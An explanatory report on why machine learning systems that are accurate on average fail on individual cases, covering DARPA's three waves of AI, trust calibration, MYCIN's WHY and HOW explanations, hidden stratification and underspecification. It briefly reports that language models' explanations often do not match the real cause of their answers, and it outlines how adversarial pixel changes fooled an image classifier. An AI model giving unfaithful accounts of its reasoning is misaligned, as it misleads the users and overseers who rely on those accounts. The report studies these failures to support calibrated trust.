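# Trusting machine learning systems that are accurate on average but unreliable case by case, and what explanation can do about it

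## Three kinds of AI system and what it means to trust one

A machine learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Engineers choose a general form of calculation, run it on many examples and adjust its numbers until the outputs match the answers they want. The result, a learned model, may label photographs, estimate whether a borrower will default, or answer questions in prose. Engineers usually judge it by its aggregate accuracy, the share of its outputs on a test set that are correct. Users see its outputs one at a time, and they cannot tell from a high aggregate accuracy which of those outputs are wrong.

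John Launchbury, a computer scientist who ran the information office of DARPA, the US defence research agency, described learned systems in 2017 as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". The phrase comes from his overview of the field, *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, in Technica Curiosa, where he paired it with a photograph captioned "A young boy is holding a baseball bat."

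The boy in the picture is a baby, and he is actually holding a toothbrush, according to *Seeing More Clearly* in Communications of the ACM. The caption came from a Stanford program. In *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, Karpathy and Li (2015) trained it on images paired with written descriptions, and the part that matches pictures to sentences achieved the best results of its day on three public datasets. Its correct captions include "black and white dog jumps over bar" and "little girl is eating piece of cake". All three captions have the same plain form, so someone who can't see the pictures can't tell which one is wrong.

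Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, had already shown the toothbrush picture in a talk at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Route Fifty's *DARPA director clear-eyed and cautious on AI* (2016) dates the talk to 2 May of that year. She said the best systems statistically beat humans at identifying images, but when they are wrong "they are wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong", as FedScoop's *DARPA director cautions on AI's limitations* reported at the time. A year later her successor, Steven Walker, said that a neural network is right 90 percent of the time and that in the last 10 percent "sometimes it really screws up", according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine* (2017).

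An error no human would make is the easiest kind to catch, as long as a person looks at the input and can judge it. Anyone who sees the photograph knows that the toothbrush isn't a baseball bat. But a person who receives only the label, or can't judge the input either, may miss the error. C4ISRNET gives the hypothetical example of software that mistakes a rake in a drone feed for an AK-47. Strange errors also make a system's failures harder to predict. We expect a colleague who handles hard cases to handle easy ones, and that works well enough with people. We can't expect the same of a system that correctly captions a dog in mid-jump and then fails on a toothbrush.

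### Rules, statistics and context

Launchbury explained the bat by placing the captioning program in a short history of AI, which he divided into three waves.

He called the first handcrafted knowledge. Experts write down what they know about a domain as rules, and a computer works out what the rules imply for a particular case. His example is TurboTax, a US program for filling in tax returns: tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to a customer's income statement. Expert systems, programs that reason with if-then rules taken from human experts, belong here too, among them the medical program MYCIN of the 1970s. Such programs reason well inside their domain, but they do not learn, and they perceive badly. DARPA saw how badly in 2004, when it invited teams to send driverless cars across some 150 miles of desert and no car got further than eight.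 The cars followed their GPS waypoints very accurately, Prabhakar, in *Powerful But Limited*, notes, but they missed obstacles or detected ones that were not there. A black shape ahead might be a rock or a shadow, and the software kept choosing wrongly. Five cars finished the course in 2005, and Launchbury credits machine learning for the difference. (The teams had also had a year to improve everything else, so the comparison is suggestive and no more.)

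The second wave is statistical learning, and face recognition is a typical product. Launchbury's account of how it works shows why engineers cannot readily explain a learned model's outputs. He treats each photograph as a point in a space with a great many dimensions. Photographs of one face clump together in that space, but the clumps are tangled up with each other, and it is very hard to describe in words what separates one from the next. A neural network is a stack of calculations, perhaps twenty layers deep, in which each layer stretches and squashes the space a little until the clumps separate. Training begins with random numbers in these calculations. The engineers run an example through the network, compare the output with the right answer, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this 50,000 or 100,000 times. Nobody writes a rule for what distinguishes Launchbury's face from his son's,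 so the engineers have no rule to look up when the separation fails.

These systems perceive and learn, which the first wave could not do. Launchbury held that they could not carry knowledge from one domain to another, did not grasp the context of their task, and had "minimal capability to reason". They also depend heavily on their data. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, kept learning from its users. People sent it offensive messages, it began to produce its own, and Microsoft had to withdraw it after 24 hours.

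The third wave, contextual adaptation, was mostly a forecast. Its systems would build explanatory models of the things they deal with and use those models to perceive, learn and reason, and perhaps to abstract. His example is handwriting. A second-wave program needs 50,000 or more samples to read digits well, but a program with a model of how the hand moves to form each digit might need only one or two, because it can work out which movement would have produced the mark on the page. He conceded that there was "a whole lot of work to be done".

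He also imagined someone asking a classifier why it had labelled a picture "cat". A second-wave system could answer only that "cat" had come out of its calculations with the highest probability. A third-wave system would answer that the animal has ears, paws and fur. Prabhakar's slides give nearly the same example under the heading of explainable AI, the subject of a DARPA research programme. According to the slides, explainable AI should let a user say "I understand why/why not" and "I know when it will succeed/fail".

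Those two reactions differ more than the slide suggests. A fox also has ears, paws and fur. If a classifier labelled a fox as a cat and its explanation listed those features, all of them would be in the picture, but they wouldn't help the user spot the mistake.

### Which parts have aged

The claim about reasoning has held up worst. In 2026 learned models solved research-level mathematics problems, which take long chains of inference, and that contradicts "minimal capability to reason". These models still seem to belong in the second wave, because they learn statistical associations from enormous datasets. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) places the field in the second wave for the same reason. If every system that turns out to reason were counted as third-wave for that reason alone, the claim that second-wave systems cannot reason would be true by definition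 and therefore uninformative.

Launchbury returned to the scheme in December 2023, about a year after the arrival of ChatGPT, the best-known product built on a language model (a learned model that generates text). In the abstract of a talk, reproduced in Galois' *John Launchbury* (2023), he says of these models that "many crazy claims are made about them" and offers the three waves as a way to understand them and discuss how people might use them. The abstract doesn't repeat or withdraw the verdict on reasoning.

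DARPA's own tone had grown more tentative by then. In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the office that Launchbury once ran, discussed language models at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank (transcript in CSIS, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). He called it a hypothesis that larger models and more data lead to more intelligent systems, said he did not know where the ceiling was, and doubted that the approach guarantees anything like human-level intelligence. He also guessed that strong entries in a DARPA contest to find software flaws would combine language models with older, rule-like methods. Launchbury's scheme holds up better here, since he had argued that neither of the first two waves would be enough alone and that researchers would have to combine them.

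A language model that accepts images can now give the reply he wanted about the cat, citing its ears, paws and fur. But Gregory Allen, who interviewed Turek, said that the explanation such a model gives often "bears no resemblance to the actual cause" of its answer. Allen stated this as established fact and cited no study, so it needs evidence from elsewhere. His point still changes what we should ask for. In 2017 the goal was a system that could give reasons at all, but by 2024 Allen described the goal as giving true ones.

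Launchbury traced unreliable outputs to missing context and weak reasoning. If the reasoning has improved, that explanation applies less, but the outputs may still be unreliable. A model that can reason through a hard problem may still get an easier one wrong, in equally fluent prose. Testing can show whether it does.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

This report has so far used "trust" loosely. Most later research starts from definitions that predate the current wave of AI and come from the study of autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See of the University of Iowa reviewed that work and found trust defined as a belief, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour. They chose to define it as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.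 The definition they report as the most widely used, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The two definitions differ on whether trust includes an intention to act, but both require that something be at stake. For most purposes, it is enough to define trust as a person's willingness to depend on a system when they stand to lose something if they are wrong.

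Reliance means acting on a system's output, regardless of how one feels about the system. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because reliance also depends on other factors, such as workload and self-confidence. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Asking people how much they trust a system therefore does not measure how they will use it.

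A driver may rely on a navigation app while having little trust in it, for example when she is late for an appointment in an unfamiliar city and follows directions she doubts. Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong, as she does if she follows the app onto a road that closed last week. If she ignores a correct detour because she thinks she knows better, that is underreliance, which means rejecting the system when it is right. Her trust is calibrated if it is high where the app is reliable and low where it is not, so that she follows it without checking on the motorway but reads the road signs in an area with a lot of construction.

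Poorly calibrated trust does more harm in professional settings. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers, and lost much of the potential benefit. A trusting disposition does not necessarily mean poor calibration, however. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, though they do not test this explanation.

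Their finer distinctions matter more here than the headline term. Trust has functional specificity when it differs between the parts and modes of a system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in the system's capability from moment to moment. Without these, a person can be well calibrated and still unable to tell which outputs are wrong. Suppose a model is right 95 times in 100, and its user knows this and trusts it accordingly. If she follows every output, she accepts all five errors. If she rejects twenty outputs at random, she discards, on average, nineteen good ones and one bad one. To do better, she needs some sign of which outputs are doubtful. A pilot can learn in which modes an autopilot is less reliable, but the caption about the baseball bat came with no such sign.

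Many learned models attach a confidence score to each output. Engineers call these scores calibrated if they match how often the model is correct, so that about 80% of the outputs scored at 80% are correct. This differs from calibrated trust, which is a property of a person, and either can exist without the other. A radiologist may learn from long experience where a program without scores tends to fail, and a user may ignore scores that are well calibrated. Scores can also be badly off, as when the vision system in Launchbury's essay labelled a doctored picture of a panda a gibbon with 99% certainty.

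Lee and See also distinguish between trust based on a system's performance (its record), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). An explanation supplies information about process. Lee and See write that operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and those algorithms "seem capable" of reaching the goal in the current situation. But an explanation can make a system seem capable whether or not it is.

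Discussions of trustworthy AI often conflate two questions: whether a user can tell when a particular output is reliable, and whether an explanation helps her tell. She needs some signal that differs between right and wrong outputs, but it need not be an explanation. A sound confidence score or a check against a second source might do. An explanation could be entirely true of the model's calculation and still read the same for right and wrong outputs. It could also be false and win the user's trust anyway, in which case she would have done better without it.

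## How rule-based expert systems explained their conclusions

A team at Stanford University developed the program MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating infections. A physician typed in facts about a patient, and MYCIN worked out which organisms might be responsible and which drugs to prescribe, often before the laboratory had identified the cause. Like other expert systems, it applied specialists' rules, and it could show the physician which rule it was using at any moment.

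This ability grew out of a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added a command that displayed the current rule as LISP code. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that the team realised at its weekly meetings that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis, another team member, then expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

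### One consultation with MYCIN

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints MYCIN's rule 009 in both LISP and English. Under this rule, if a bacterium is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the genus Neisseria.

The .8 is a certainty factor, which expresses how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the conditions were definitely true. MYCIN tracks the certainty of the conditions separately, and it accumulates evidence when several rules support the same conclusion. In one consultation, its certainty that an organism was E. coli rose from .47 after one rule to .55 after a second and .74 after a third. The same organism also scored .7 for Bacteroides and .4 for Klebsiella. The three scores add up to far more than 1, so they can't be the probabilities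 of rival answers. In many rules, according to Clancey in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the number reflects both likelihood and how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A certainty factor of .8 therefore doesn't mean that the conclusion is right 80% of the time, as a calibrated confidence score would.

MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looks up the rules that draw conclusions about identity and tries them in turn. When a rule depends on missing information, finding that information becomes a new goal, and MYCIN either looks for rules about it or prompts the physician for it. As it goes, it builds a history tree that records each goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why.

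In Scott and colleagues' example, the goal at the top of the tree is to identify an organism from a blood culture. Rule 009 has failed, and MYCIN is now trying Rule 003, which requires the organism's broader category. Rule 037 can supply the category, but only if it is known where the patient caught the infection. No rule can determine that, so MYCIN asks the physician, in question 15, whether the infection was acquired in a hospital.

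The physician types WHY. MYCIN displays its interpretation of the question, then Rule 037 in two parts. The first part lists the conditions already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The second part gives the condition still to be established and the conclusions that would follow. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli, and weak evidence (.1) that it is a species of Pseudomonas.

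Typing WHY again moves one level up the tree, and MYCIN displays Rule 003 to show that it uses the category to determine the identity. Typing HOW moves down the tree. Each line of the display has a number, and when the physician asks how MYCIN concluded that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). When the physician then asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, MYCIN prints "You said so" and refers to question 11.

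The first display listed the organism's relation to oxygen, "facultative", as an established fact, just like the stain. Only a physician who thought to ask HOW would have found out that "facultative" was an inference, with some evidence against it.

### Why the trace matches the reasoning

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. MYCIN's explanations are faithful because the program generates them from the rules it runs. The specialists' rules all use the same 60 basic components, and each component has a template for turning it into English. To explain a step, the program fills in the templates for the rule it is running. Rule 037, for example, needs no separately written description that could come to disagree with the rule.

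Programmers could more simply write the explanations in advance and store them alongside the code. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, calls this canned text and points out that someone can change the code without updating the text, so that the explanation no longer describes what the program does. An explanation produced directly from the code, as in MYCIN, has to match it.

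The guarantee had a small gap. MYCIN's explanation routines read the rules but not the interpreter, the part of the program that decided which rule to try next. Instead, the programmers wrote their own knowledge of the interpreter into the routines. If a later programmer had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, MYCIN could have printed the right rule but given the wrong reason for trying it.

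A faithful trace helps a physician catch some kinds of errors more than others. If the laboratory misread the stain, a physician who types HOW can see that the conclusion depends on the answer to question 11 and recheck it. If Rule 037 is medically wrong, MYCIN will display it just as accurately, and only someone who knows enough microbiology to dispute it will notice the error.

### How good the advice was

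*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979) compared the program with physicians on ten cases of meningitis. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer, so the researchers concealed the source of each prescription. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. MYCIN received the same information. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

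Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions came in random order and a uniform format, and the specialists did not know that a program had written some of them. Each specialist first recommended a treatment, then marked every prescription as equivalent to that recommendation, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

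| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
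| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, on just ten cases. The safer conclusion is that its advice was about as good as the Stanford specialists', not better.

The evaluators often disagreed with each other, so the 65% figure does not mean that MYCIN was wrong about a third of the time. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the eight evaluators prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. MYCIN had no failures by the narrower standard of whether the treatment would have worked against the organism that turned out to be responsible. The hospital's own physicians had none either, but they achieved this by prescribing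 broadly. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation, and they leave open whether practising physicians would accept the program, what it would cost and how it would affect patients. A limit that matters more here is that the evaluators saw prescriptions without MYCIN's reasoning and could not type WHY or HOW. The study measured the quality of the advice over a set of cases, but it gives no evidence on whether a physician with access to the trace could have picked out the prescriptions that the experts rejected.

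### What physicians said they wanted

The MYCIN team thought explanation would determine whether physicians used such programs at all. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981) surveyed 146 physicians on this question. It asked them to rate the importance of 15 things a computer consultant might have to do, on a scale from −2 to +2, with negative scores meaning unimportant.

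A program's ability to explain its decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42. Being available at any time and place ranked second, with 1.14. The demand that a program never make an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, and the demand that it never make an error in planning treatment averaged −0.25.

The statements about errors asked for perfection, which physicians know human consultants don't offer either, so the low scores don't show that physicians cared more about explanations than about accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe take those scores to mean that physicians would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert. They also conclude that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. That is a prediction about behaviour, but the survey measured only what physicians said they wanted, not how explanations changed their decisions.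 A physician might sincerely put explanation first and then skip it on a busy ward, or might read an explanation and follow bad advice more readily because of it.

The sample was also skewed toward physicians receptive to computing. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing. The other 61 came from a group of Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians, 41% of whom returned the questionnaire.

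The team had conflicting hopes for explanation. Teach and Shortliffe recommend that a program justify its advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists persuasion among the reasons for explanation, and argues that people who find a program's reasoning sensible on several test cases will be more likely to trust it on new ones. That may well be true, but they will be just as likely to trust it when it is wrong.

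### Reciting a rule and justifying it

MYCIN's explanations had a more basic shortcoming. William Clancey, a member of the team, discovered it when he built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had assumed that rules from experts would make sense to learners, and he was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student.

Clancey's best-known example is a MYCIN rule about an antibiotic: if the patient is under eight years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. The reason is that tetracycline settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN doesn't contain this reason and can apply the rule perfectly well without it, so a student who asks why will only get the rule back.

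A physician who knows only a rule, and not the reason for it, can't tell when to break it. Clancey imagines a child with an infection that could be fatal. A physician who understands that the rule against giving children tetracycline protects their teeth may decide to prescribe the drug anyway, because it won't kill the child.

A person who asks a program to explain itself might want it to trace its conclusion, by showing the steps that led to it, or to justify the conclusion, by showing why those steps are reasonable given what we know about the subject. MYCIN could only trace its conclusions. When a physician asked WHY, it always gave the rule it was trying to apply and the goal that rule served, even if the physician wanted to know why anyone should believe the rule.

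The same was true of the order in which MYCIN asked its questions. The program tried its rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when somebody had entered them. It might therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids, and a student could reasonably assume that an expert had chosen that order. Within some rules, the order of the conditions did have a purpose, but MYCIN couldn't state it. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, which spared the physician a pointless question about a small child. The rule's author knew that, but MYCIN had only a list of conditions, with nothing to mark one as a filter for the next.

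We shouldn't hold MYCIN to a standard that people don't meet. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly hadn't been relying on those reasons. A justification can also be satisfying, and even useful, without being true. Clancey reports that medical students learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing the bacteria eating the glucose. Research had discredited this account, but it was still a good way to remember a correct rule.

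### XPLAIN: keeping the programmer's reasons

William Swartout found the same problem in a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that advised on doses of digitalis. Digitalis is a heart drug that is hard to prescribe because the toxic dose is not far above the useful one. The program could describe its own code in English, but the descriptions were often unhelpful. When asked how it had checked a patient's thyroid function, it listed several pieces of internal record-keeping that meant nothing to a physician, and mentioned only indirectly that it was going to lower the dose.

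In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows try out the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout had to answer the question himself. The patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The programmers had used such knowledge to write the program, but they had not needed to include it in the code. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

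His solution was XPLAIN, a program that writes the advice program and records its reasons. XPLAIN starts with a model of the facts, such as that either low blood potassium or too much digitalis makes parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance called ventricular fibrillation. It also starts with general principles about what to do. One principle is that the advice program should reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that can cause the same danger as an overdose.

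XPLAIN searches the model for conditions that fit the principle. It finds low potassium and high calcium, and for each it writes code that checks the patient and adjusts the dose. It also stores the principle and the facts that led to that code. When the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level and the physician types "why", XPLAIN can retrieve this record to explain that low potassium and digitalis both increase the risk of fibrillation, so the program will lower the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks why the program needs the calcium level, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points to the similarity with potassium.

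This is a justification, and it is faithful because the principle the physician reads is the one that produced the code. Swartout (1983) argues in *XPLAIN* that such explanations build trust and can also show when a program "is being pushed beyond the bounds of its expertise". The second claim matters more to a user who needs to know which outputs to doubt. A physician who sees that the program is lowering a dose because of potassium may notice something unusual about the patient that makes this reasoning inapplicable. Swartout supports his case by inviting readers to compare XPLAIN's explanations with the older ones. This comparison can fairly show that the new explanations contain more, but it doesn't test whether physicians make better decisions with them.

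The justifications also have to stop somewhere. XPLAIN can state that low potassium affects the heart's rhythm, but it can't tell a physician why. Clancey had noticed that such explanations can go on indefinitely. Justifying the tetracycline rule, for example, soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. How far an explanation should go depends on what the reader already knows.

Tong reports in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, written around 1990, that almost all commercial expert system shells (ready-made programs to which a customer adds rules) had adopted MYCIN-style explanations, which trace the steps of the system's reasoning. To explain the rules themselves, most shells used prewritten text, which might no longer match the code.

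### Cost, brittleness and perception

Expert systems could show their reasoning because people had written it down, which took a lot of specialists' time. Yu and colleagues attribute MYCIN's strong performance partly to its very detailed knowledge of meningitis and to frequent updates, some from the latest journals. MYCIN's rules were also hard to revise, even though anyone could read them individually. When Clancey and a colleague reorganised them into a new program, NEOMYCIN, which made the strategy behind the questions explicit, they needed many hours with the people who wrote the rules to work out what the various conditions were for.

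The rules were also brittle. They worked in situations that the people who wrote them had foreseen, and could fail in others. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by Coccidioides, an organism that patients normally encountered by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. This time, freak winds had carried it to them. A human expert could work out what had happened, because the disease was the same and only the route of exposure was new. MYCIN couldn't diagnose such a case from its rules, and it had no model of the disease to reason from.

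Finally, these programs relied on people for their observations. Somebody had to look at a slide and enter the fact that the organism was gram-negative before MYCIN could use it. Even in the blinded evaluation, MYCIN worked from summaries that a person had compiled from the patients' records. This is reasonable in a hospital, where the laboratory will examine the slide anyway, but it could not work in DARPA's desert cars, which had nobody on board.

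Learned models could take in the image directly, without an expert spelling out every rule. Some of these models are simple enough for a person to follow in full. But if a physician asked how a large neural network had identified a bacterium as gram-negative, the answer could no longer be "You said so", and there would be no rule to print instead.

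## Why high average accuracy says little about a single output

If a model is 95% accurate on average, a case drawn at random from the test set, or from a stream of cases just like it, has a 95% chance of getting a correct output. But a user has a particular case, and she usually knows something about it that the average doesn't take into account.

Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 cases. It is right on 97% of the 9,500 cases that are of a common type and on 57% of the 500 that are of a rare type. That is 9,215 plus 285 correct outputs, for an overall accuracy of 95%. A second model that was right on 95% of each type would get the same score. But a user with a rare case can expect the first model to do little better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, and rare cases account for 215 of its 500 errors while making up only 5% of the test set.

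The chance that an output is correct can also depend on what the output is. Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 1% of them have. The test detects 95% of the sick (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the healthy (its specificity). Of the 100 sick people, 95 test positive, and so do 495 of the 9,900 healthy people. Only 95 of the 590 positive results, about 16%, are therefore correct, compared with 9,405 of the 9,410 negative results, or more than 99.9%. The test's overall accuracy is 95%, but neither kind of result is correct 95% of the time. A program that labelled everyone healthy would be 99% accurate but would detect none of the sick people.

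### Which group a case belongs to

Replacing the overall accuracy with the accuracy for a case's group is difficult because every case belongs to many groups, and accuracy can differ between them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) breaks down the results of a neural network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The network found 98.1% of all the fractures in the test set. It found all 192 moderately displaced fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones (through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90% of the 38 that a radiologist had marked as subtle.

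Suppose a patient has a moderately displaced cervical fracture. The network will almost certainly find it if we judge by one group, but has about a 9% chance of missing it if we judge by the other. We could look only at patients who belong to both groups, then narrow further to those who share her age, bone density and X-ray machine. Each narrower group resembles her more closely but contains fewer patients, which makes the estimate less reliable. Eventually she is the only patient in the group, and there is no error rate to estimate because the network is either right or wrong about her.

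Choosing which group's error rate to apply to a single case is what philosophers call the reference class problem. We can use the data to estimate an error rate for any group with enough members, but not to decide which group to use. In practice, people choose groups that are large enough to measure and that they have reason to think differ in ways that matter. This is sensible, and a subgroup's error rate is usually more informative than the overall one. But the reasons come from knowledge of the subject, such as fractures and X-ray machines when a model reads X-rays, and two well-informed people may choose different groups and arrive at different odds for the same patient.

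### Chest drains and other shortcuts

Sometimes nobody has recorded the feature that matters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a network for reading chest X-rays, using a public collection of 112,120 films labelled for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung. It can be fatal if untreated, and the usual treatment is a drain, a tube that lets the air out. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain visible. The labels didn't cover drains, so the radiologist added that information for the pneumothoraces in the test set.

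The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. When it reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there wasn't. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis was more dangerous.

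The drain had become a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right label in the training data but isn't what the user wants the model to detect. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case from dermatology, in which a network relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they judged to be cancerous. A test set from the same clinics contains the same ink, so the shortcut raises the measured accuracy, but it stops working on patients a doctor hasn't yet examined. An explanation that correctly identified the network's reliance on the ink might have exposed the problem.

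Software can find some of these groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard clustering method to sort the pneumothorax films by the network's internal numbers. In the cluster with more errors, 17% of the films showed drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with fewer. On a collection of bone X-rays, however, the method did not separate the groups they were looking for. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such methods may fail because training pushes a network to ignore incidental variation between images, so its internal numbers may not preserve the difference that causes the errors. Hospital records don't necessarily help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which imaging systems fail do not always match the categories that developers have on file.

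### New conditions and altered images

In the examples so far, new cases come in the same mix as the test cases. If the model from the first example were used at a hospital where half the cases were of the rare type, its accuracy would fall from 95% to 77%, even though the model had not changed.

Accuracy can fall further when inputs are unfamiliar. D'Amour and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that labels 75.9% of the photographs in the ImageNet test set correctly. Its accuracy was 25.9% on ObjectNet, a collection that shows some of the same kinds of object in different settings and positions, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies of the ImageNet pictures. BiT, a larger classifier trained on far more images, fell from 86.2% on ImageNet to 52.0% on ObjectNet and 55.5% on the pixelated copies. BiT did better on all three sets, but for both classifiers the ImageNet score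 was a poor guide to accuracy on the other two.

A person can see that a picture is pixelated, but may not see the changes that make a vision system mislabel an image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph of a panda that a network labelled correctly. For every pixel, they calculated which direction of change would increase the network's error, then shifted the pixel very slightly in that direction. The network labelled the result a gibbon with 99% certainty, though to a person it looks like the same panda. Each shift has almost no effect alone, but the effects add up over many thousands of pixels, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel out.

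Ordinary photographs almost never contain a pattern like this by chance, so testing a model on them gives almost no evidence of how it handles such patterns. This matters if someone stands to gain from an error. A bank that scans cheques therefore can't ignore the problem, though a hobbyist sorting holiday pictures probably can.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks with the same design and training data often pick up different shortcuts and fail on different cases, so shortcuts in the data don't fully explain the failures. Starting training from different random numbers produces a different network. Many of these networks fit the data about equally well and get similar scores on a test set of similar cases. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with equivalent test scores. Which of these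 models the engineers get is partly a matter of luck.

Fifty ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random start, scored within a fraction of a percentage point of each other on ImageNet. Thirty versions of BiT shared most of their training and differed only in the random choices of the last stage. The table shows how often two networks of the same kind gave different labels to the same picture, averaged over all pairs.

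| Networks | Test set | Average accuracy | Pictures on which a pair disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% |
| 50 × ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% |
| 30 × BiT | ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% |
| 30 × BiT | ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% |

When two networks disagree about a picture with one correct label, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement doesn't show that the label is right, because both networks can make the same mistake. The ResNet-50 networks are each wrong on about 24% of ImageNet, but a pair disagrees on only 16%, so both give the same wrong label on at least 8% of the pictures.

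The same thing happened with ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions again differed only in the random start of the last stage of training. Their performance varied more from version to version on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The confidence scores of two versions were about equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras, but one version's scores were clearly better calibrated on the new camera. A hospital that compared their calibration only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

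Even small models used under unchanged conditions can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features. Of these people, 25 have neither feature, 25 have both, 25 have only the first, and 25 have only the second. The right answer is "yes" only for people with exactly one feature. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four groups right. Four different classifiers reach this 75% maximum, each wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and nobody gets the same answer from all four.

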